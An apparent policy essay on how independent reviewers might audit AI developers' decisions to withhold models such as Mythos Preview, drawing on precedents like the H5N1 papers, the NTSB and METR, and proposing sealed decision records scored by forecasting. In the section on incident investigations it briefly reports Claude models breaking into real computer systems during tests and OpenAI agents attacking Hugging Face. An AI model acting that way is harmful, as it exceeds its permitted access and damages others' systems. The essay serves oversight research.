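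*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a plan for outside audits of AI companies led by the research institute AVERI, argues that a fee that doesn't depend on the findings isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper estimates that a moderately thorough audit of a leading AI company would cost $1 million or more. To keep such a client below 15%, an audit firm would need annual fees of at least $6.7 million, and to keep it below 10% it would need more than $10 million. Because there are few leading developers to audit, most specialist firms would struggle to stay under either limit.

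### Who has a stake in the verdict

A developer that withheld a model wants people to believe the decision was right, partly so that they will take its next warning seriously. Its rivals may want the decision to be judged wrong. For example, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, so a finding that such models were too dangerous to sell would reflect badly on OpenAI.

Security companies know the subject best, but most have something to sell, and Project Glasswing's partners benefit from privileged access to Anthropic's models. A government that ordered a restriction would, like a developer, be reviewing its own decision.

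According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation can meet these conditions and still have an interest in the verdict. For example, Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's main business is hosting open models, so it would have a reason to find that withholding a model was unnecessary.

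Excluding everyone with a stake in the decision would leave very few people who understand the models. A reviewer can use evidence from interested parties, especially tests that others can repeat, as long as those parties don't write the conclusions.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two teams had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should publish the results. The board recommended publishing the conclusions but redacting other parts. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this advice unprecedented. Board members feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the virus, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

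The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision. Both appeared later that year.

The board could have been right both times, because the manuscripts had changed before it reversed its advice. When it did so, it was deciding what to do next, and didn't rule on whether its 2011 advice had been justified.

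The board had some of what a reviewer needs. Its members read the full papers, and they published a divided vote, which showed outsiders how close the second decision was. But it was not very independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency it advised. NIH had paid for both studies and would decide what to do with the advice. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained afterwards that officials had arranged a one-sided set of speakers for the March meeting, which can bias a verdict even when members vote freely.

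The board also lacked a practical middle option. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that US and Dutch export rules were among the obstacles to sharing the full details only with scientists who needed them. A reviewer of an AI developer should likewise check which alternatives were practical before criticising the developer for rejecting them.

### Accident investigators

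The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is more independent. The president appoints its five members for fixed terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can come from one party. The board can subpoena documents and publishes its findings. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions.

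Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board determine the probable cause of an accident without assigning legal blame, and people who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from being frank. Someone reviewing a decision to withhold a model could similarly establish what the model could do and what the managers knew, and leave any punishment to others. Fact-finding would be less separate from blame, though, because calling a decision unjustified criticizes the people who made it.

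Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies check themselves. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

Crash investigators start work after a crash, but withholding a model causes no accident that would prompt a review. A board for AI would need a rule for when to begin one, for example whenever a developer says publicly that a model is too dangerous to release.

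### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacking incidents. Its members were government officials and private experts. According to Gizmodo, it investigated the Log4Shell vulnerability, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 compromise of Microsoft email accounts. The board could not subpoena anyone, but it still concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 breach. So a board that relies on cooperation can criticise a powerful company, at least when the harm is already public and refusing to help would look bad.

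The government that appointed the board's members could also dismiss them. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all members of its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop misusing resources. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the board was then investigating how a China-backed group had hacked nine US telecommunications firms. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said it had taken a few years to settle how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected new members to start largely from scratch.

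The blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by someone who had worked with two other DHS committees, predicted that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. This was a guess, since no replacements had been appointed yet. But even if the motive really was to save money, the dismissals stopped an inquiry. Reviewers therefore need fixed terms, especially on a board that might have to criticise the June 2026 order.

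### Secret software flaws

The US government also withholds dangerous information of its own. An agency that discovers a software flaw can either report it to the manufacturer for repair or keep it secret for use in spying and law enforcement. Since at least 2010, officials have weighed these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules published in 2017, representatives of several agencies discuss each flaw, and each year they reconsider any they have kept secret.

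The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Its yearly reconsideration of secret flaws would suit withheld AI models well, because the case for withholding weakens as other developers catch up. Including agencies with different interests also helps, since a department that protects computers can argue against one that breaks into them. But all these agencies belong to the same government, and the National Security Agency, which uses secret flaws for spying, runs the process's secretariat.

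Outsiders can't check the NSA's decisions to keep software flaws secret. In 2015, the agency said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. If it reviewed 1,000 flaws, it kept up to 90 secret, and those could be the most dangerous ones. If an AI developer privately reviewed its own decisions to withhold models and published only totals, the public couldn't check those decisions either.

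### The official institutes

The UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI have public funding, specialist staff and experience testing models that most people can't use. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are among the best outside evidence about that model.

AISI and CAISI both depend on developers for early access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a reviewer that relies on voluntary access can't insist on seeing the evidence for a past decision. CAISI's independence is also in question for the suspension of Fable 5, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension.

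Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the companies. They would prefer private auditors to do most of the auditing while public authorities accredit them and punish negligence, much as in financial auditing. That would also avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. But private auditors would depend on developers for work, so the problem of who pays them would matter more.

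### METR at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on terms that have changed considerably over 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

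In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

The first major test of these terms came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly how much they can't check. This is better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

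The same evidence led to a dispute between Anthropic and the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked the company for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

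Byrne's distinction would be useful in reviewing a decision to withhold a model, because some of the evidence might be instructions for an attack. A few outsiders could check the verdict against the full record without making those instructions public. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but it is unclear how they would enforce this against an American company.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two organisations' employees are too close socially. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

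METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which answers part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes. The objection about authority is still correct. Anthropic's chief executive has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank can't withdraw, whereas METR relies on criticism that can embarrass Anthropic.

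Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have no clear standard to check a company against, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't develop such standards, and everyone has to trust the auditor's intuition. The same is true of decisions to withhold models. Two honest reviewers could see the same documents and disagree about whether a 1% chance of an attack was a reasonable estimate, and readers could choose between them only if the evidence were published.

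### Investigations of AI incidents

The Decoder reports that METR has also called for independent researchers to investigate serious AI misbehaviour, or at least to review the company's investigation. Two agreements show how much the terms of such an investigation can vary.

METR is to examine four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says that METR will have wide access to records, that employees may share confidential information with it, and that the initial eight-week review can be extended if both organizations agree.

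METR and the research organisation Redwood Research agreed to a much narrower inquiry at OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The inquiry covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, not whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the breach went or whether OpenAI had investigated it well. Redwood Research took no payment, but an investigator can be financially independent and still be unable to ask the questions most likely to embarrass the company. A similarly limited review of a withheld model would let investigators test the model but not ask why managers rejected restricted access.

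### Whether anyone has judged a past decision to withhold

None of these reviewers appears to have published a verdict on whether a developer was right to withhold a model. AISI and CAISI measure capabilities. METR mostly judges whether a company's account of its current risks is sound, a closer but still different task. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of a withheld model would have no evidence from public use.

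METR's closest example is its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This shows that an outside team can assess a past risk and partly disagree with the company about it. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have released or withheld anything.

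Shevlane's doctoral dissertation is the closest thing to an independent review of the GPT-2 decision. A university student doesn't need OpenAI's approval to publish, and Shevlane's interviews revealed motives that OpenAI's announcements had left out. But Shevlane couldn't require anyone to talk or hand over documents.

AVERI's proposals would give auditors much of what they need, including internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months gathering direct evidence and could confirm, for example, that a company had followed its own rules for approving a release.

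The plan proposes extra reviews after events such as releases and serious incidents. A decision not to release a model would not obviously count as such an event, though auditors could easily treat "this model is too dangerous to release" as a safety claim to verify. A "staged release board", suggested in 2021, would have been better suited to reviewing such decisions, but no such board seems to be operating.

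Anthropic has one internal body that could commission a review, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust may request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August edition. The trustees could also use their influence to ask for a review of the Mythos Preview decision. It would be better for someone other than management to choose the reviewer, even if the reviewer's access still depended on the company.

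### What the law requires

Current laws on advanced AI mainly address the danger of releasing a model. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU's code of practice fully covers intentional misuse, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only partially.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Deployment includes giving a model to outsiders to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, so the programme probably counted as deployment. The law doesn't require a public report on a model that never leaves the company.

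Large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The summary can cover a withheld model, but it is confidential, and the risks from a company's own use may differ greatly from the risks of criminals using the model.

California's SB 53 might apply to a dishonest decision to withhold a model, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If managers invented a danger for publicity, the state's attorney general could demand internal documents to prove the case and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. It also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the damage is very large, so a developer that exaggerated how much its model would help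 human hackers might not break this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in an amended form close to California's law. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban would have penalised developers only for releasing a model too early, not for withholding a harmless one for years.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any potential reviewer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models itself or through experts it appoints, and fining companies. These rules apply to models on the EU market. They might cover a model that European companies have only restricted access to, but they mostly don't cover one that stays inside an American laboratory. Developers that follow the code of practice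 must explain to the Commission why the risks of releasing a model are acceptable, but they don't have to explain a decision to withhold one.

None of the three laws requires a developer to justify withholding a model or gives an outside reviewer a general right to examine that choice. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This promise may produce useful reviews, but the companies still choose their reviewers.

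A government order is easier to review under existing law than a company's decision, though the courts are a poor option. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, is better placed to review the June order. Its head serves a single 15-year term, it has a legal right to agencies' records, and it publishes most of its reports. It could request the evaluation that Kessler says the government made before suspending Fable 5. It has no comparable right to Anthropic's files, so reviewing the April decision to withhold Mythos Preview would require the company's consent or a subpoena from Congress.

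## How an audit of a past decision would be run

There is no established procedure for auditing a decision to withhold a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest published plan. It proposes that AI companies record every consequential decision before acting on it, and that reviewers use the record if something later goes wrong. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea. The plan mainly addresses decisions to train, release or run AI systems, and it needs several additions before it suits a decision to withhold one.

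| Step | From the published plan | Added for withheld models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal a decision record | A record of the evidence, the objections and who decided | Numerical forecasts, conditions for release, a review date and a public hash |
| 2. Fix the trigger for a review | A serious bad outcome, or signs that the process failed | A comparable open model, or a fixed date |
| 3. Judge the decision and the outcome separately | Reviewers judge the decision, not the outcome | One panel that doesn't know what happened, and another that studies the outcome |
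| 4. Retest the model | – | A comparison with the tools available on the day of the decision |
| 5. Gather evidence of misuse, defensive use and costs | A note of what happened afterwards | Data from partners, investigators and the developer's accounts |
| 6. Publish a verdict | A public summary, with reasons for leaving anything out | Graded verdicts, a stated confidence and any dissent |

### Sealing the decision record

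The decision-makers write the record before they announce their decision. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan, the record states who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public gets a summary. Only the supervisor learns who objected, so junior staff can speak up without risking their careers.

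For a withheld model, the record also needs these entries:

- **Feared harm:** who would misuse the model and how, how likely this is and how much damage it would do.
- **Evidence:** the test results, including reassuring ones, and the exact version of the model tested.
- **Alternatives:** other options, such as releasing the model with one capability blocked, and why the managers rejected them.
- **Forecasts:** what the developer expects to happen, with probabilities and dates.
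- **Conditions for release:** the test result or event that would end the restriction.
- **Review date:** when the developer will reconsider, even if nothing has changed.

A forecast has to be precise enough for a stranger to say whether it came true, such as "There is a 70% chance that within six months anyone will be able to download a model that scores within five points of ours on this exploit test." "Rivals will catch up soon" is too vague. The margin matters because GLM-5.3, for example, came within three points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so it would count as equivalent under a five-point margin but not under a rule requiring an equal score. The choice of test matters too, since GLM-5.3 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym.

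The developer can keep the record secret and still prove that it existed by a certain date by publishing a hash of it, as Anthropic did on 7 April for its reports of unpatched flaws. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that a hash proves nothing about what a file contains, since the file could be empty. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of two records, predicting disaster in one and calm in the other, and later reveal whichever looked better. Developers should therefore publish one hash for each decision and immediately give a copy of the record to an outsider.

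### Scoring the forecasts

Reviewers can score a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gave a 70% chance of an open equivalent within six months scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one appears, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes.

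Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a developer's managers think there is a 70% chance of an open equivalent but write 90% to make their warning sound more urgent. If they are right about the 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Writing 70% would give them 0.21.

A reviewer can learn little about a developer's judgement from a good score on one forecast. Calibration is more important, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives the example that about 70% of the events someone rates at 70% should happen. Suppose a calibrated developer's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, while an overconfident developer's come true only half the time. If a reviewer thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind, one successful forecast raises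 the probability that it is calibrated from 50% to just 58%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 40 forecasts.

Small samples mislead even in large studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested AI models on 568 questions and found an odd spike in Claude's results. Only three of Claude's forecasts fell between 50% and 60%, and all three events happened. Three events that each have a 55% chance would all happen about one time in six.

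Developers rarely withhold models, so one forecast per decision would be too few. Each decision's record could contain ten or more forecasts, such as how many flaws partners will repair by a certain date. These forecasts would not be fully independent, because an unexpectedly strong open model could make several of them wrong at once. Reviewers would do better to pool forecasts from several developers and to include decisions to release models as well.

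The Brier score also works badly for the disasters that developers fear most. If one developer puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another at 0.01%, and no attack happens, both scores are almost zero. If an attack does happen, the scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, even though the second forecast was much worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends also using the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. After an attack, the score would be −4.6 for the first developer and −9.2 for the second. But under any scoring rule, a disaster that didn't happen provides little evidence about which forecast was better, so most of the forecasts should be about more common events.

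### When the review starts

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan, a review starts after a serious bad outcome or a credible sign that the process failed. Withholding a model rarely produces either, so the record should name another trigger. A natural trigger is the release of a comparable open model, because by then the delay has largely done whatever good it could. The record should also set a latest date for the review, perhaps six months after the decision, in case no such model appears.

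The developer should choose the test and the score that would make a rival's model count as comparable before it knows how rivals will perform. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down beforehand what will count as success. Someone outside the company should then decide whether a new model meets that standard, since a developer that wants to postpone its review could always find some test on which the rival is worse.

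Their plan for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would give every agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless its owner renews it. As another safeguard, a restriction on a model could expire in the same way, so managers would have to give new reasons for keeping it.

### Two panels

The first panel judges the decision using only the record. Its members don't know what happened next, because people who know an outcome can't reliably ignore it. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* shows how tempting it is to judge by results. Two months after Anthropic's announcement, he pointed out that the world had not ended and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's managers could not have known either of these things in April.

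It would be hard to find experts who hadn't heard what became of a famous model. The simplest solution is for the first panel to meet within a few weeks of the decision, before much is known about the outcome, and to seal its judgement until the review starts. For older decisions, organisers could remove names and dates and mix the record with records of other decisions, but many experts would still recognise GPT-2.

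Each member should write down an estimate before the panel discusses the case. Take the earlier example, in which a delay costs $80 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion attack by three-fifths. The delay is worthwhile if the original chance of an attack was above about 0.67%. Suppose five members put that chance at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, but four of the five are high enough to justify the delay.

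The first panel can also judge the length of a delay without learning how the delay ended. Organisers show the panel later evidence, such as a rival's launch or a new safeguard, in date order. After each item, they ask whether the members would still withhold the model.

The second panel estimates how dangerous the model turned out to be, how long the lead lasted, what defenders did with the time and what everyone else lost. It doesn't see the first panel's judgement until it has finished. If the first panel supports the decision but the second finds that it did more harm than good, the managers may have been unlucky. The two panels can then look for the forecast that went wrong, which is more useful to the next developer than blaming the managers.

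### Retesting the model and gathering the evidence

To measure marginal risk, testers compare the withheld model with the best tools that were public on the day of the decision. They give each model the same software, instructions, number of attempts and budget. They use software versions from that day and block internet access so that no model can look up later repairs. Old models suit this test because a model trained before a repair can't have memorised it.

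Vidoc Security ran a small retest when it reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with older models. It concluded that the main building blocks were already available outside Project Glasswing, but making them work reliably was still hard. A full retest would include Mythos Preview and flaws that neither Anthropic nor a security company had selected.

Auditors also need the right copy of the withheld model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mentions snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. An auditor should test the version without safeguards to learn what a thief could do, and the version customers would have received to learn what a public release would have done. The developer could identify each copy in the decision record by publishing a hash of its weights.

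While the testers work, the second panel collects repair dates from partners, incident records from investigators and sales figures from the developer. The panel should decide how to count this evidence before seeing it.

An audit is easier when the record contains specific predictions. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about, and it expected "many more patches to land soon". If it had instead predicted that maintainers would patch half of the 530 by the end of August, the panel could now score the forecast.

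### Graded verdicts

A yes or no would hide most of what the panels learn, so they choose from five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Warranted | The evidence supported a delay of about this length, and people used the time reasonably well |
| Warranted but too long | The evidence supported a delay, but the restriction continued after the reasons for it had gone |
| Warranted but poorly used | The evidence supported a delay, but the developer or its partners did much less with it than they could have |
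| Unsupported | The evidence at the time did not justify withholding the model, even if things turned out well |
| Undetermined | Missing evidence could easily change the verdict |

A delay can be both too long and poorly used. The government's suspension of Fable 5 was too long if a pause of a day or two was reasonable and the other sixteen days were not.

The panels publish how confident they are and let members who disagree explain why. A confidence level is especially important when only one panel has reviewed the evidence. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies how to combine expert estimates of risk, reports that panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points. If one panel is 60% confident that a delay was warranted, another could easily conclude that it probably wasn't.

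"Undetermined" could become an easy way to avoid criticising anyone, so a panel that chooses it should list the evidence it lacks and who has it. If a developer refused to hand over its test results, the panel should say so in its verdict. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want a company's inadequate answer to be published as a non-answer, with the company named.

### A trial run on Mythos Preview

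Anthropic published no decision record for Mythos Preview, but its system card has a section on how the company decided. The section describes a 24-hour check before staff could use an early version widely, and explains the restriction itself in a few sentences. Interviews and later posts add some of the missing details.

| Item | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Severe damage to economies, public safety and national security | Any estimate of how likely or how large |
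| Evidence | Test results and examples, published on the day of the announcement | What managers had seen when they decided, and any internal objections |
| Alternatives | Anthropic had no formal plan to release this version to everyone | Which options it considered and why it rejected them |
| Forecasts | Rivals would match the model in 6 to 18 months | A probability and a definition of "match" |
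| Condition for release | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | A test that the safeguards had to pass |
| Review date | A promise to report publicly within 90 days | A date for reconsidering the restriction |
| Trigger for a review | None | A definition of a comparable model |
| Judgement without hindsight | None | A panel that read the evidence in April |
| Retest | Outside tests of Mythos Preview and of some rivals | A comparison with April's public models on equal terms |
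| Misuse and defensive use | Totals for open-source software and a few partners' results | Partners' repair dates, and how quickly users installed the repairs |
| Costs | Amodei's general description of a lost lead | Anthropic's own estimate of lost sales, and what users lost |

The forecast comes from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Axios (2026) reported on 8 April that he expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months. GLM-5.3's weights appeared in under five months and GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so the first comparable model arrived earlier than he predicted, whichever of the two is counted. His forecast can't be scored because he gave no probability, but it would have scored 0.64 if he had been 80% sure of his range and 0.36 if he had been 60% sure.

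A panel would also ask what the forecast was based on. The same Axios article reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which it planned to offer only to a small group of companies. Anthropic could therefore have expected a rival model soon, but may have had no reason to think the public could buy one within weeks.

Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version to the general public, and that it chose the restricted launch after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from early testing. This complicates the audit's central comparison, because if Anthropic would have spent another two months preparing the model for the public anyway, the restriction delayed public release by much less than nine weeks.

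The hardest question is whether Anthropic could have adopted its June alternative, releasing Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters, any earlier. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. The filters may have improved quickly, or they may have been nearly ready when Anthropic called them inadequate. Dated test results for the filters would settle this. If the filters already worked in late April, ordinary users waited about six weeks longer than necessary.

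Anthropic's April announcement gave more prominence to the flaws the model had found than to its skill at building exploits. Cheng and colleagues stressed that skill in May. A sealed record would also show, though this matters less, whether the managers had ranked these two fears in April.

On the public facts, the decision to restrict Mythos Preview on 7 April was probably warranted (about 70% confidence). There was good evidence of a jump in exploit building, the lead was long enough to matter and the delay was fairly short. An audit can't determine whether the restriction lasted too long without the test results for the filters, or whether people used the delay well without the partners' data, though progress on open-source software was clearly slow. A dissenting member could reasonably argue that Anthropic should have released the model in April with all cybersecurity requests blocked,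 since nothing public shows that this was impossible.

### Objections

**Companies will write the records for the auditor.** Once managers know that outsiders will read a record, they may ask lawyers to draft it and have the real argument off the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record can end up being just for show, and warn that a company may log objections only after it has decided. Auditors can compare the record with messages and draft announcements from the same weeks, and interview the people who objected. They can also count how many decisions changed after an objection, because a company that recorded fifty objections and changed nothing was probably collecting them for show.

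Developers could also manipulate their average score by adding easy forecasts. A forecast of 90% that fails scores 0.81, which is very poor. If the developer adds nine forecasts at 99% that all come true, its average falls to 0.081. That looks better than the 0.096 that *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists for superforecasters on a set of real questions. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the questions and compare each forecast with other people's forecasts of the same event.

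**The most important evidence may be secret.** *Claude Mythos #3* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) quotes an example from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic said its most direct piece of evidence on whether AI had sped up the research behind the model was also the one it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave outside reviewers more detail, but readers had to trust them.

A partial solution is to set a date when each piece of secret evidence can be released. The details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, so an auditor of Mythos Preview could publish most of the evidence within a year or two. This works badly for biology, where instructions for making a virus stay dangerous. Verdicts on models withheld over biological risks will depend more on trust, and auditors should state less confidence when outsiders can't check the main evidence.

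**Audits could discourage caution, or reward it too much.** A developer that expects criticism for withholding a model may release it instead, or withhold it without telling anyone. But if auditors usually approve of caution, withholding a model becomes an easy way to win praise. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate the first danger with surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They also warn that people who face too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

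Both problems shrink if penalties depend on the record rather than the verdict. A developer would face penalties for writing no record, hiding test results or punishing someone who objected, but not for an honest judgement that turned out to be wrong.

Auditors would also need to look for unannounced restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with limits on helping people develop advanced AI models, which the system card described as invisible to the user. The model still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made its answers worse. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the limits visible. Customers can't ask for a review of limits they don't know about, so the rule on decision records has to cover hidden limits too.

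**An audit that starts only when a developer withholds a model would miss decisions to release one.** Anthropic would have to defend its restriction of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI would not have to defend selling GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. This would give developers an incentive to release models to avoid being audited.

The solution is to require the same record for every major release and audit some of them at random. Part of the material already exists because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, some rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. If the leading developers release twelve major models a year and auditors choose three, the audits would cost at least $3 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more each. The extra records would also supply many of the forecasts that reviewers need to judge calibration,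 and show whether developers who warn of danger predict it any better than those who don't.
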